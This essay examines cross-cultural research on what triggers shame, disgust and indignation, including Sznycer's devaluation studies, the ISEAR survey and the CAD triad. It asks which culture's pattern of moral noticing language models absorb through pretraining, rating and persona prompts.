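# Cultural differences in what provokes shame, disgust and indignation, and whose pattern language models learn

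## How emotions direct moral attention, and how a language model is trained

Shame, disgust and indignation are moral emotions, which people feel in response to good and bad conduct, their own or others'. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt places anger and disgust among the emotions people feel when they condemn others, and shame among those they direct at themselves. What provokes these emotions differs partly between societies, and researchers disagree about how deep the differences go. That disagreement now extends to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from text that comes mostly from a few languages and cultures, but people in many countries ask the chatbots about parents, in-laws, money and manners.

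### A refused plate

A young man is visiting a friend's family. The friend's grandmother has cooked all afternoon, and when she offers him a plate, he says no thank you, he isn't hungry. Her niece, who is at the table, takes this as a serious slight. The young man's colleague, who is also there, just thinks he isn't hungry, and would struggle afterwards to remember that anyone had offered him a plate.

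The niece's response can have four distinct parts. She notices that a younger person turned down an older person's food without taking even a mouthful to be polite. She feels angry on the grandmother's behalf. She may then moralise the refusal, which means judging that it would be wrong for any guest in any house and should be stopped or punished. Finally, she may show her anger, or say nothing because scolding a guest would be ruder than his refusal.

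Noticing, reacting, moralising and showing usually occur together, but any of them can occur without the next. A visiting anthropologist might notice the slight and feel nothing. The niece might feel stung by the refusal but not think it wrong for everyone, because she thinks this is just how her family does things. The requirement that a moral judgement apply beyond one's own household has a long history in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes R. M. Hare's version as the most widely discussed. Hare proposed that moral rules must be "universalizable", with no names or definite descriptions in them. A rule about how people treat this particular grandmother would fail Hare's test, but a rule about how the young treat the old could pass it.

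Showing is the only one of the four steps that the others at the table can observe, and it is a poor guide to the other three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion gives two explanations. Some psychologists hold that each basic emotion produces its own facial expression in every culture, but that local "display rules" about who may show which emotions can partly mask it. Alan Fridlund argues instead that facial displays are signals to an audience, which people produce when they expect to gain from them. On either account, the others cannot tell from the niece's calm face whether she is calm.

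The colleague's case is odder because he didn't notice the slight, so he never judged it trivial. *Mistakes We Make (2002)*, a dissertation on failures of moral perception, divides moral judgement into recognition, deliberation and decision, and a person who misses the morally important features of a situation fails at recognition, before deliberation begins. Such a person isn't aware of a disagreement, so if the niece later complains to the colleague, he will probably be surprised rather than unconvinced.

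The two of them differ in what is morally salient to them, meaning what stands out as morally important before any reasoning about it, and how strongly. Some selection of this kind is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* gives the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose in occupied France between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He gave both claims more importance than eating French cheese or wearing a uniform. He need not have had a principle in mind, and might have been thinking only of his mother and certain fellow Frenchmen.

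### What shame, disgust and indignation respond to

A trigger is the kind of act or event that provokes a given emotion. A young guest's refusal of an elder's food triggers anger in the niece but no emotion in the colleague. Triggers alone cannot explain emotions, because the same event can move one person to anger and another to pity, or one person to both on different days. In 1960 the psychologist Magda Arnold proposed that a person's appraisal of an event gives rise to the emotion. Appraisal here means how the person interprets the event, including who caused it, whom it threatens and which standard it breaks.

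Richard Lazarus, another psychologist, broke appraisals down into six questions. Does the event bear on something I care about? Does it help or hurt? How does it involve my sense of who I am? Does anyone deserve blame or credit? Can I cope with it? How are things likely to go from here? The niece's anger fits this scheme. She cares about her aunt's standing in the house, the refusal damages it, and she blames the young man. If the friend now whispers that the young man is fasting, the plate is still full, but the niece no longer has a reason to blame him, and most of her anger will probably fade.

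The three emotions differ in their typical appraisals, and one dinner can supply all of them.

Indignation is anger at a wrong, whether done to oneself or to others. In Lazarus's scheme, which philosophers have adopted, anger represents a slight, so the niece can justify hers by pointing to whatever made the refusal slighting, such as the offhand tone. Of the three emotions, indignation is also the most closely tied to judging that someone has acted wrongly. *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action*, by Hooker, discusses a definition on which guilt, resentment and indignation are appropriate only when someone has acted wrongly. Some act-consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject that link and treat these reactions as a means of deterring bad behaviour. The definition does not include shame or disgust, and people can feel either when nobody has done wrong.

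Shame arises when people read an event as showing that they fall short of an ideal they hold for themselves. If the guest catches the niece's eye and realises how he must look, he may feel ashamed, because he had thought of himself as well brought up. Guilt is closely related, but it requires people to blame themselves for a moral transgression. The guest could be ashamed of his clumsiness without thinking that he had wronged anyone.

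A disgusted person sees something as foul and contact with it as contaminating. Spoiled food and bodily waste are the plain cases, but disgust also extends to acts and individuals that people regard as degraded. Perhaps the grandmother's dish was blood sausage, and the young man made a polite excuse because it disgusted him. In that case, his disgust led to a refusal that made someone else indignant.

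Distinguishing triggers from appraisals also clarifies how cultures differ. "Disrespect makes people angry everywhere" and "refusing food makes people angry only in some places" can both be true, because people in different places may disagree about whether refusing food is disrespectful. Evidence that an appraisal leads to the same emotion in two countries therefore doesn't show that the same events provoke that emotion in both.

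So far the emotion has come after the noticing, but emotions also direct what people notice. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argues that emotions control salience by narrowing down what a person attends to and which inferences they draw, since there are far too many of both to consider. For example, when a hiker meets a grizzly bear, fear fixes the hiker's attention on the animal, what its movements mean and ways of escape. Anger can do something similar at the table. Once the niece is angry, she notices that the guest has left his phone beside his glass and hasn't asked the grandmother a single question. Ancient philosophers disagreed about whether this effect helps or harms moral judgement. Aristotle observed that cowards overestimate dangers and the rash underestimate them, and he wanted people to train their emotions to help them see clearly, while the Stoics thought that emotions got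 in the way.

De Sousa also suggests how people acquire these habits, which matters a good deal for language models. On his account, people learn each emotion through "paradigm scenarios", which pair a type of situation with the responses that count as normal in it. Both biology and culture help to determine what is normal. Children first meet the scenarios in daily life. Stories, art and the surrounding culture then reinforce them, and literature later refines them. On this account, the niece has seen people refuse a plate a number of times, and has heard of more refusals in family stories that reflect badly on the person who refused.

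### Barbara Herman's rules of moral salience

The American philosopher Barbara Herman reached a similar idea starting from a different problem. In Kantian ethics, people test the principle on which they propose to act, their "maxim", by asking whether everyone could act on it. They have to describe the act before they can apply the test, and the result depends heavily on how they describe it. The young man could describe the same refusal as "I decline food when I am not hungry", which looks harmless, or as "I brush aside an old woman's hospitality when it doesn't suit me", which doesn't. The test gives him no way to decide which description to examine.

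Herman answered that people bring "rules of moral salience" to a situation. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, gives their form as "x is morally salient", where x stands for an ordinary feature such as lying, stealing, helping or keeping a promise. With such a rule, a person recognises that a lie calls for moral judgement, but the rule doesn't determine whether a particular lie was justified. One might say that the niece has a rule about elders and food that the colleague lacks.

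Upbringing supplies a large part of such equipment. Herman (1997), in *Moral Literacy*, compares moral competence to reading. Nearly everyone can learn it, but people can exercise it only in a local idiom, through "a culturally based lexicon of basic moral wrongs and injuries". She does not conclude that all lexicons are equally good. In Tsu's reading, what belongs among the rules depends on Kant's demand to treat humanity always as an end, so a society could teach its children to notice the wrong things. Herman also thinks people can work around what their upbringing left out. A driver with a blind spot learns to turn her head further or adjust the mirrors. A man who hears that his good-natured teasing humiliates people may dispute whether it does, but if he is morally literate he knows that his own description of it doesn't settle the matter. Likewise, the colleague can take the niece's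 complaint seriously before he can see what she saw.

Tsu doubts that rules can identify everything that matters morally, because any feature can become morally important in some situation. For example, wearing yellow shoelaces matters if you promised your girlfriend to wear them on your next date, but no finite list of morally important features would include yellow shoelaces. A defender of Herman could reply that only the promise is important, not the laces. Tsu finds this far-fetched, since it implies that a person could take the promise seriously while attaching no moral importance to the thing promised. The defender could also say that real commitment to keeping promises includes being alert to what one promised. Tsu answers that a tired person may overlook the laces and still be fully committed, which the person shows by changing them as soon as someone reminds him. Tsu prefers a view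 he draws from the philosopher John McDowell, that moral sensitivity is part of a shared form of life and does not consist in applying rules.

The objection seems good against the claim that a list of rules covers everything people notice. It is much weaker against the more modest claim that people learn what to notice from those around them, which Tsu's alternative also allows. Some philosophers who side with Tsu appeal to connectionism, the approach in cognitive science that models thinking with networks of simple connected units instead of explicit rules. Language models are very large networks of that general type. Nobody wrote a rule about grandmothers into one, so if it reliably picks out the slight in a story about a refused plate, it learned to do so in training.

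### Pretraining, post-training and persona prompts

Pretraining is the first stage and uses most of the text. Engineers gather web pages, books, articles and computer code and split them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

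Some of those tokens come from stories about dinners, with fragments such as "He waved the plate away, and the old woman". In some books she sets the plate down without a word and the room goes quiet, while in others she shrugs and offers it to somebody else. To predict the text well, the model has to learn which continuation goes with which sort of story, using clues such as names, places and the language of the text. One model can therefore learn several patterns of noticing. Its default pattern is what it treats as morally important when a user's question neither names nor implies a culture.

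A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which makes it an unreliable assistant, so developers give it post-training. They train it on examples of good replies. They also have people compare pairs of replies, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Another model may do some of the comparing, often using a written list of principles. Suppose a user writes, "I told my friend's grandmother I wasn't hungry. Was that all right?" One reply assures him that nobody has to eat when they don't want to. Another suggests that he may have hurt her and could ring to thank her for the evening. A rater who prefers the first reply passes on a small piece of a cultural pattern, probably without thinking of it that way, and so does whoever wrote the principles.

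A persona prompt, which comes later still, is an instruction to answer as a person of a stated nationality or group, such as "answer as a retired teacher from Isfahan would". It changes none of the model's parameters. The instruction becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it shifts which continuations are likely for as long as it remains in the conversation. Only a comparison with retired teachers in Isfahan can show whether the shifted answers resemble theirs.

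None of this requires the model to feel anything. The psychologist Klaus Scherer counts five components in an emotion: an appraisal, changes in the body, a tendency to act, an outward expression and a subjective feeling. Writers describe all of these, and a program that predicts words can learn which situations go with which words without having a body. Similarly, a historian who has read enough court memoirs can say which bow would have insulted a duke without being insulted herself. Researchers have found internal representations of emotions in a model, but a representation that helps predict what an angry person will say next does not show whether the model feels anger. This report leaves that question open, because a copied pattern of noticing affects the people who take the model's advice whether or not the model feels anything.

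Critics of appraisal research have long objected that when people report why they felt an emotion, they reveal their beliefs about what makes it appropriate, which may not be what caused it. The same objection applies to written accounts of emotion. A model trained on text could therefore learn very accurately when people in a society think one ought to be ashamed, but much less accurately when they actually are.

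When someone tells a chatbot about a dinner like the one with the refused plate, does the answer reflect the niece's sense of what matters, the colleague's, that of the people who rated the training replies, or a mixture that belongs to no particular society? Can anyone deliberately choose the pattern the chatbot follows, and if so, should it be the developer, a government, the community concerned or the user?

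## The case that moral emotions have much the same causes everywhere

If the same things shamed and angered people everywhere, it would matter much less whose writing a language model had learned from, because almost any large collection of human stories would teach it the same pattern. Some psychologists think people are nearly that alike. Elliot Turiel, for example, claims that morality everywhere centres on harm, but his claim concerns judgements more than emotions. The most developed case about an emotion is the one Daniel Sznycer, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides make about shame.

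### Shame as a forecast

The three researchers start from how human ancestors lived, as foragers in small groups who often went hungry, fell ill or got hurt. In UC Santa Barbara's *The Universality of Shame*, an article about the research, Sznycer describes "a world without soup kitchens, police, hospitals or insurance". Whether someone survived a bad month depended partly on how much the rest of the group would give up to help.

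That willingness could shrink when people learned something that made a woman seem less useful, less trustworthy or less able to stand up for herself. They then gave her welfare less weight, so they helped her less and harmed her more readily. Sznycer and his colleagues call this lowered regard "devaluation", and among foragers it could be fatal.

Anyone tempted to do something disreputable therefore had to weigh what she would gain against the help she would lose. Suppose a hungry forager could steal food worth five units to her, and the others are sure to find out. She is better off leaving the food alone if she would lose help worth eight units, but taking it if she would lose only three. She has to judge that loss before she acts, so she needs to estimate how badly the others would think of her for each thing she might do.

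On this theory, shame is that estimate. The more regard a person expects to lose by doing something, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out, the more it hurts to imagine having done it. Someone with too little shame would do things that lost her more than she gained, while someone with too much would avoid things that were worth the disapproval. A person who did only what others wanted would also be easy to exploit.

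Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues (2016), in *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures*, call this the information threat theory, because the danger is that damaging information will reach other people. They compare shame to pain, which stops people from injuring their own bodies. The theory also explains why ashamed people hide the damaging fact and, if it gets out, withdraw, try to placate others or become more cooperative. Some turn aggressive, which could make sense when threats are the only bargaining power they have left.

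The theory also explains why people can be ashamed when nobody has done wrong, since illness or ugliness can lower a person's standing too. Sznycer reports other experiments in which people who knew they had done nothing wrong felt shame because others viewed their actions badly.

Other psychologists regard shame as a harmful reaction that concerns how a person sees herself, and think worry about other people's opinions comes afterwards. Their view gives no particular reason to expect the strength of one person's shame to match the opinions of people she has never spoken to. Sznycer and his colleagues predicted that the two would match closely, act by act.

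### From three countries to fifteen communities

They first tested this in the United States, India and Israel, with 438 participants and up to 29 short descriptions of people, such as a man with poor table manners or one who looks after his children badly. Some participants rated how negatively they would view such a person, while others imagined being that person and rated how much shame they would feel. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so nobody could have matched one answer to the other.

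Sznycer and colleagues averaged the ratings for each description and calculated the correlation between the two sets of averages. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in exact step, and 0 means that they show no tendency to rise or fall together. The correlation was 0.69 in the United States, 0.79 in India and 0.67 in Israel. Shame in each country also correlated with the opinions of people in the other two, at 0.64 on average.

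The researchers ran a second study in the United States and India to check whether participants were only reporting how unpleasant each situation would be. Separate groups rated shame, sadness and anxiety. Shame correlated with devaluation at 0.79 and 0.82, compared with 0.37 and 0.57 for anxiety and 0.23 and 0.36 for sadness. General unpleasantness therefore doesn't explain the result.

Results from three countries could not settle whether the pattern is universal, because all three are mass societies in close media contact and the Indian participants answered online in English. For *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) therefore questioned 899 people in 15 small-scale communities. These communities included Shuar hunters and gardeners in the Ecuadorian Amazon, Amazigh farmers in Morocco, Ik villagers in Uganda, herders in Tuva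 and Mongolia, and fishing communities in Japan.

This time there were 12 scenarios. Some described conduct: stealing from the community, breaking promises, being stingy, being lazy and having sex with many people. Others described misfortunes or shortcomings: being ugly, sickly or unintelligent, having few skills, telling stories badly, being unable to produce enough to eat, and being easy to push around. One group in each community rated how negatively they would view such a person, from 1 to 4 (up to 7 in Morocco), and a separate group rated how much shame they would feel. The shame question did not mention other people's opinions, so participants had to make any connection themselves.

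| Comparison | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Shame and devaluation in the same community | 0.84 | 0.69 to 0.94 |
| Devaluation in two different communities | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.99 |
| Shame in two different communities | 0.69 | 0.15 to 0.95 |
| Shame in one community, devaluation in another | 0.69 | 0.21 to 0.95 |

Shame correlated with local opinion in all 15 places. It matched local opinion more closely than foreign opinion in 170 of 210 comparisons, although only 95 of those differences were statistically reliable. We would expect a closer local match if people are predicting what their own neighbours will think.

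More surprisingly, the communities agreed with each other. Shame ratings from Chilean fishing people and Mongolian herders correlated at 0.95. Communities that were close together, spoke related languages or shared a religion agreed no more than others did, so contact between neighbours probably doesn't explain the agreement. Thirteen of the 15 communities judged theft most harshly, and the other two ranked it second.

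Theft scores far above the other acts in some places, and this accounts for part of the correlations but not all of them. In Le Morne, a village in Mauritius, leaving theft out lowers the correlation between shame and devaluation from 0.93 to about 0.83, which is still high.

The measurements have some weaknesses. Sznycer and colleagues concede that they never asked what people thought of someone before learning that he was lazy or stole, so their "devaluation" is a low opinion rather than a measured fall in opinion. They also questioned the Shuar in Spanish and the Amazigh farmers in Moroccan Arabic, and a second language's word for shame may not mean quite the same as the first language's. In Tuva, people agreed very little about how bad the acts were, so it is doubtful that there was a single local opinion to forecast.

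Both groups might also have been reporting the same local rule. A villager who knows that people there look down on laziness can use that knowledge both to rate a lazy man and to say how ashamed he ought to feel. Sznycer and his colleagues answer a related worry, that participants only imagined their shame, by pointing out that the theory is about imagined shame, since people have to feel shame in advance for it to deter them. This answers that worry well, but it doesn't show that participants were reporting a feeling rather than a rule about when to have one.

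### What a correlation leaves out

Here are invented ratings from three villages, on the same scale from 1 to 4.

| Act | Village A: view of the person | Village A: own shame | Village B: view of the person | Village B: own shame | Village C: view of the person | Village C: own shame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an elder's food | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Boasts about his pay | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
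| Arrives an hour late | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Interrupts a guest | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Within each village, the shame people feel about an act and how badly others think of someone who does it have a correlation of 1. The correlation between Villages A and B is also 1, because both rank the acts in the same order with the same gaps between them. Yet people in B think no worse of a guest who refuses an elder's food than people in A think of one who interrupts. Village C ranks the acts in reverse order, so its correlation with A is −1, even though its people predict their own neighbours' opinions without error.

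The 0.84 figure supports the theory that shame forecasts local opinion, but it would be just as high if every community disapproved of different things. The evidence for common triggers comes from the other three rows of the results, where most pairs of real communities were far more like A and B than like A and C.

The lowest correlation for shame, though, was 0.15, between highland farmers in Cotopaxi, Ecuador, and Amazigh farmers in Morocco. The Moroccans rated being easy to push around as shameful as theft, and only breaking promises as more shameful, while the Ecuadorians rated being easy to push around the least shameful of the 12.

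Correlations can't show how strongly people feel. In a supplement to the 2018 study, Sznycer and colleagues report that average shame at being stingy was 3.75 in Enugu, Nigeria, and 1.53 in Le Morne, yet the correlation between shame and devaluation exceeds 0.9 in both places. The researchers warn against comparing such levels, since people in some places may be readier to use the top of a scale. The warning is fair, but this habit may not explain the whole gap. It should also raise the ratings for theft, where Enugu was only 0.6 higher, although a rating already above 3 has little room to rise.

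The researchers also found that between 7% and 23% of the variation in shame ratings, depending on the act, was associated with the community a person belonged to, and they think even this overstates the real differences. Matsumoto, Nezlek and Koopman (2007), in *Evidence for universality in phenomenological emotion response system coherence*, found something similar in a survey of students from 37 countries, where most of the variation in ratings of emotional experience, expression and bodily sensations was between individuals in the same country. These figures are a good reason not to treat "the Japanese" or "Nigerians" as if they all felt one way. They are weaker evidence that cultures are alike, because careless answers and passing moods also count as variation between individuals, which makes the share associated with culture look smaller.

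### "He is lazy" or "He fishes only once a week"

The most serious objection is to the wording of the scenarios. The researchers deliberately wrote "He is lazy" rather than "He fishes only once a week". A participant who reads "He is lazy" applies her own idea of laziness, which may mean missing a day's fishing in one village and never mending the nets in another. Participants in the two villages can then give the same rating while thinking of different behavior. The wording therefore left out much of the detail on which cultures might disagree.

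Sznycer and his colleagues had already discussed this problem in the three-country study. Whether a trigger looks universal, they say, depends on how abstractly one describes it. People everywhere may look down on those who do something polluting or cowardly, but what counts as polluting or cowardly differs. For an Orthodox Jew, mixing meat and milk is polluting. An 18th-century European aristocrat would have been a coward if he didn't answer a public insult by challenging the offender to a duel. They chose the abstract wording because they wanted to know what shame is for, and they think it evolved to help people avoid losing the regard of others, whatever the local reasons for losing it.

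Sznycer and colleagues also wrote concrete scenarios for the United States and India, drawing on anthropology, history, people familiar with both countries and a website of advice for visitors to India. They expected some scenarios to cause similar shame in both countries and others to cause much more in one than in the other. Shame in one country matched opinion in the other only when the two countries' opinions were correlated.

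This reply defends the theory well, since shame that tracked foreign opinion when local opinion differed would be useless for predicting how local people would react. But accepting it means giving up much of what someone might want from the claim that moral emotions have the same causes everywhere. The mechanism is still shared, as is a rough ranking of broadly described faults, but the details vary from place to place.

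The researchers accept that shame differs between cultures, and they expect some of the differences to follow a pattern. They say shame has "open parameters", which are set by a person's surroundings. For example, people should be less prone to shame if they have qualities that others value highly, or if they can easily make new friends to replace the ones they lose.

The results count against the stronger claim that each culture decides from scratch what to look down on. If that were right, we would not expect so many unrelated communities to think worse of a thief than of a sick man, even when the scenarios are described abstractly. A language model trained mainly on English text could therefore learn a rough ranking of faults that holds in most places, though it could still be wrong about particulars such as food.

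### What students in 37 countries remembered

Sznycer and his colleagues similarly explain anger as a means of bargaining with people who give one's welfare too little weight, but their experiments concern shame. Klaus Scherer and colleagues gathered wider evidence from 1984 to 1992 in a survey known as ISEAR, which covered 2,921 students in 37 countries. Researchers have since used the students' descriptions of their emotions to test language models.

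Each student recalled recent occasions of joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt, and answered questions about how they had interpreted, or appraised, each event: whether it was expected, pleasant or unfair, whether it helped or hindered their aims, who was responsible, whether they could cope with it, whether people they knew would call the behaviour immoral, and how it affected their self-esteem. *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal* (Scherer, 1997) combined the answers into a profile for each emotion in each of six world regions.

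The regional profiles were much alike, with an average correlation of 0.80 across all seven emotions. Students generally remembered anger as a response to something unfair and immoral that someone else had done, and shame as a response to something they had caused themselves, which lowered their self-esteem. The correlation for anger was 0.87, which is good evidence that students in very different places link indignation to the same interpretation of events. It was about 0.7 for shame and 0.61 for disgust. The figure for disgust may be low partly because its profile stayed close to average on most questions, so small differences could easily reorder it.

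Scherer also checked whether the answers were enough to identify the emotion. A statistical procedure using seven of the questions identified the right emotion 39% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. It classified disgust as anger more often than as disgust, and shame as guilt more often than as shame. Disgust involves more than these questions covered, perhaps including the sense of contamination, and the survey can't show whether that part is the same everywhere.

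Scherer (1997), in *The Role of Culture in Emotion-Antecedent Appraisal*, also reported that African students tended to see the events behind their emotions as more immoral, more unfair and more often caused by someone or something else, while Latin American students tended to see them as less immoral. Events that African students remembered as shameful scored 0.43 standard deviations above average for immorality, while those of Latin American students scored 0.19 below. Two people who both say they were ashamed may therefore differ in whether they think anyone did wrong.

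Scherer's sample probably made people look more alike than they are. The participants were university students in major cities, many of them in places with strong Western influence, and he says this may have reduced the chance of finding cultural differences. He also accepts that their answers may partly reflect shared ideas about which events suit the word "anger" or "shame", which is an old objection to research on appraisals.

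Matsumoto and Wilson (2022), in *A Half-Century Assessment of the Study of Culture and Emotion*, still cite cross-cultural studies of this kind as evidence that both the events that precede emotions and the appraisals are universal. Scherer and Wallbott (1994), who ran the survey, were more cautious about the events. In *Evidence for Universality and Cultural Variation of Differential Emotion Response Patterning*, they concluded that each emotion brings much the same pattern of reactions everywhere, but that cultures differ in important ways in what sets it off.

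The survey's design supports that caution. It named an emotion and asked people to describe an event, so two people's profiles for anger might have matched even if the niece described the refused plate and the young man's colleague described a landlord who kept his deposit.

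## The case that cultures teach people to notice different things

Cultural psychologists pay more attention to the events. They describe an event to people, or ask them what happened to them that day, and compare responses across societies. They expect the responses to depend on what people in each society believe a person is and what they believe people owe one another. On this view, the niece and the young man's colleague are equally capable of anger, but they grew up with different ideas about what a guest should do.

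### Autonomy, community and divinity

The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues collected Indian Hindus' explanations of why various acts were right or wrong. The explanations fell into three groups, which Shweder calls ethics. In the ethic of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences and rights, and an act is wrong if it hurts someone or limits their freedom. In the ethic of community, a person holds a position in a family or group, and does wrong by neglecting the duties of that position or disrespecting those above them. In the ethic of divinity, a person carries something of God within, and does wrong by degrading the body or soul or by disrespecting sacred things.

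Someone who thinks only about autonomy will see little wrong with the young man refusing the plate, because he may decide for himself what he eats, while someone who thinks about community will see him failing in his duty as a guest and as a younger person. In *Moral Psychology*, Dungan and Young summarise Shweder's findings that Westerners mostly explained wrongness in terms of autonomy, while Indians also appealed to community and divinity. The difference is one of emphasis, since most societies show some trace of all three.

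If each ethic also had its own emotion, Shweder's theory would predict what provokes people's feelings as well as how they explain their judgements. Rozin, Lowery and colleagues proposed in *The CAD Triad Hypothesis* (1999) that people respond to violations of autonomy with anger, of community with contempt (a cool feeling of being above somebody), and of divinity with disgust. The name comes from the initial that each ethic happens to share with its emotion in English.

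The researchers gave psychology students in Philadelphia and Hiroshima a list of situations and analysed the responses to 27 of them. Some students chose the face an onlooker would make from six photographs showing contempt, anger and disgust. Others chose from words for the three emotions. Students could also answer that nothing fitted. The table gives the average percentage who chose the emotion the hypothesis predicts.

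| Violation of | Predicted emotion | US, faces | Japan, faces | US, words | Japan, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Anger | 57% | 53% | 58% | 46% |
| Community | Contempt | 66% | 53% | 28% | 26% |
| Divinity | Disgust | 71% | 53% | 79% | 46% |

The predicted emotion was the most popular of the three in all 12 cases. Students chose it 52% of the time on average, compared with the 29% that Rozin and colleagues would expect from chance. One situation was a teenager who starts dinner before everyone else has food. About three-quarters of the students shown photographs in each country picked a contemptuous face for it, but only 30% of the Americans given words picked "contempt". Neither the English word nor the Japanese *keibetsu* seems to describe what people feel about bad manners.

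The figures for disgust are weak evidence about morality, even though they look strong. Only five situations covered divinity, and three of them involved rotten meat, a corpse and an apple with a worm in it. People can find rotten meat disgusting without thinking that anyone has sinned. The other two were about conduct: shaking hands with someone in an incestuous relationship, and hearing about a 70-year-old man who has sex with a 17-year-old. Japanese students most often chose the contemptuous face for both.

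Rozin and colleagues also asked 36 American and 100 Japanese students to read descriptions of the three ethics and decide which one each situation violated. On average, only 43% of the Americans and 40% of the Japanese chose the most popular answer for each situation. Students in both countries thought that pushing into a queue violated community, although the researchers had written it as a violation of autonomy. Most of the Americans did not treat the divinity situations as moral matters. The link between ethics and emotions held when the researchers used the students' own classifications, with an average correlation of 0.49, but it was stronger among Americans than among Japanese.

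The researchers acknowledged the trouble they had, and one of their explanations applies to the niece. If people believe elders have a right to respect, they will see a young person who fails to show it as violating someone's rights. The niece might therefore be angry for the same reason an American is angry about a stolen purse, and the two would differ only over what people have a right to. This makes it hard to predict an emotion from the act alone. Later researchers have also found that violations of autonomy and violations of community both tend to provoke several unpleasant emotions at once, most often anger.

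The study also gave little support to the idea that Japanese people think more about community. Japanese students chose that ethic for 30% of their answers and American students for 34%. Shweder's scheme seems more useful as a list of reasons people give than as a guide to which emotion they will feel. Rozin and colleagues suggested repeating the study in rural Hindu India, where people weigh the three ethics very differently than American students do.

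### Arranging for anger or shame

Batja Mesquita and Michael Boiger, psychologists at the University of Leuven in Belgium, argue instead that people in a society organise daily life so that the emotions they value occur often and the ones they disapprove of occur rarely. In the United States, they say, people value anger because it helps individuals stand up for themselves, and dislike shame because it damages self-esteem. In Japan, people value shame because it makes them aware of their shortcomings and helps them adjust to others, and disapprove of anger because it threatens harmony.

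Boiger, Mesquita and colleagues (2013), in *Condoned or Condemned*, illustrate this with an exchange from an internet forum. An American teacher in Japan complained that pupils at his school had to say "I'm being rude" whenever they entered the staff room. He thought the words were empty, since the pupils had done nothing to apologise for. A Japanese woman answered that people in Japan feel ashamed of causing trouble for others or needing their help. She saw a disturbance to people at work in what the teacher saw as just walking through a door. Japanese schools also set aside time at the end of the day for *hansei*, when children reflect on what they could do better, whereas American parents and teachers protect children from shame with frequent praise.

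To test the claim, the researchers collected real incidents that had made American and Japanese students angry or ashamed, and wrote short descriptions of 80 of them. Of 163 other students in the two countries, half rated the anger incidents and half rated the shame incidents. They rated from 0 to 6 how likely most students they knew were to experience each situation, and how likely it was to make those students angry or ashamed.

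Americans thought the more infuriating situations were more common. Each extra point for anger went with a 0.22-point increase in rated likelihood, compared with a 0.09-point decrease among the Japanese students. The pattern for shame was the opposite, as the theory predicts, but much weaker. Each extra point for shame went with a 0.05-point decrease in likelihood for Americans and a 0.04-point increase for Japanese. Neither shame figure is reliably different from zero, though they differ reliably from each other. The patterns were stronger when students rated incidents from their own country.

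These are opinions about how often things happen, and they could come from films or from what people say about their own society. The researchers' records of daily life give the theory less support. They had earlier asked 53 American and 50 Japanese students about their emotions four times a day for a week. The Americans reported 31 incidents of anger with other people and 9 of shame, while the Japanese reported 35 of anger and 6 of shame.

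A later diary study fits the theory better for shame but no better for anger. In *Protecting autonomy, protecting relatedness*, Boiger, Uchida and colleagues (2016) had 52 American and 65 Japanese students write about their day every evening for a week. The Japanese reported shame on 42% of days and the Americans on 24%, while anger was about equally common, at 41% and 38%. The true difference in shame may be smaller, because anyone who reported an incident had to answer more questions about it, and most of the Americans were unpaid, so they had a reason to say that nothing had happened. The evidence on anger is mixed, since Kitayama, Mesquita and Karasawa (2006) found that Americans experienced more anger than Japanese.

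A diary also can't separate what happens to people from what they notice. After the dinner with the refused plate, the niece would have written something under "anger" and the colleague would have left the page blank, although they sat at the same table. The two explanations probably reinforce each other. For example, a child who has to apologise at the staff-room door every day gets a lot of practice at noticing when she is disturbing people.

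### What people are ashamed of

Boiger and Mesquita's 2013 research also examined which situations provoke the strongest feelings. A further 160 students sorted the same incidents into groups of their own choosing. In both countries, the groups for shame separated personal failings, such as not having called home for weeks, from losses of face, such as being overheard by a stranger while talking to oneself. They also separated shame that other people caused, for instance through ridicule, from shame that people brought on themselves, for instance by getting everybody lost after claiming to know the way.

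Japanese students found an incident more shameful when it involved a loss of face and when the person had caused it. American students found it more shameful when it exposed a personal failing and when somebody else was responsible. These differences were reliable, and larger among the Japanese students. Students in both countries grouped the incidents in much the same way, which makes the contrast more convincing because it suggests that they understood the stories similarly but disagreed about what was shameful in them.

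The researchers expected similar differences for anger but did not find them. Both groups were angrier with people close to them. Japanese students were also angrier when others were inconsiderate, as the niece thinks the young man was, but the difference from the Americans was too small to be reliable. On this evidence, American and Japanese students differ more in what shames them than in what angers them. This would fit Scherer's finding that the interpretation behind anger varied less between regions than the one behind shame.

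The students who kept diaries also recorded how they had interpreted each incident. When angry, both groups blamed others more than themselves, and to the same extent overall. The Japanese students shifted some of the blame towards themselves when they were angry with someone close, but blamed distant people even more than the Americans did. It would therefore be wrong to say in general that the Japanese students blamed themselves. When ashamed, they thought more about others' opinions of them than about their own responsibility, while the Americans thought about both equally.

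All of this comes from university students in two rich countries. Boiger and colleagues report that Belgian students grouped the incidents in nearly the same way, which suggests that the distinctions aren't limited to Americans and Japanese. But these findings don't show what would shame people who aren't students, such as a Japanese fisherman or an American grandmother.

### When shame turns into anger

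Psychoanalysts call anger caused by unbearable shame "humiliated fury". Several studies have found that people who are more ashamed also tend to be angrier, and some psychologists took this to be part of human nature, but almost all of the participants were Western. If Mesquita and Boiger are right, Americans, unlike Japanese people, have a reason to exchange shame for anger, since they approve of anger and dislike shame.

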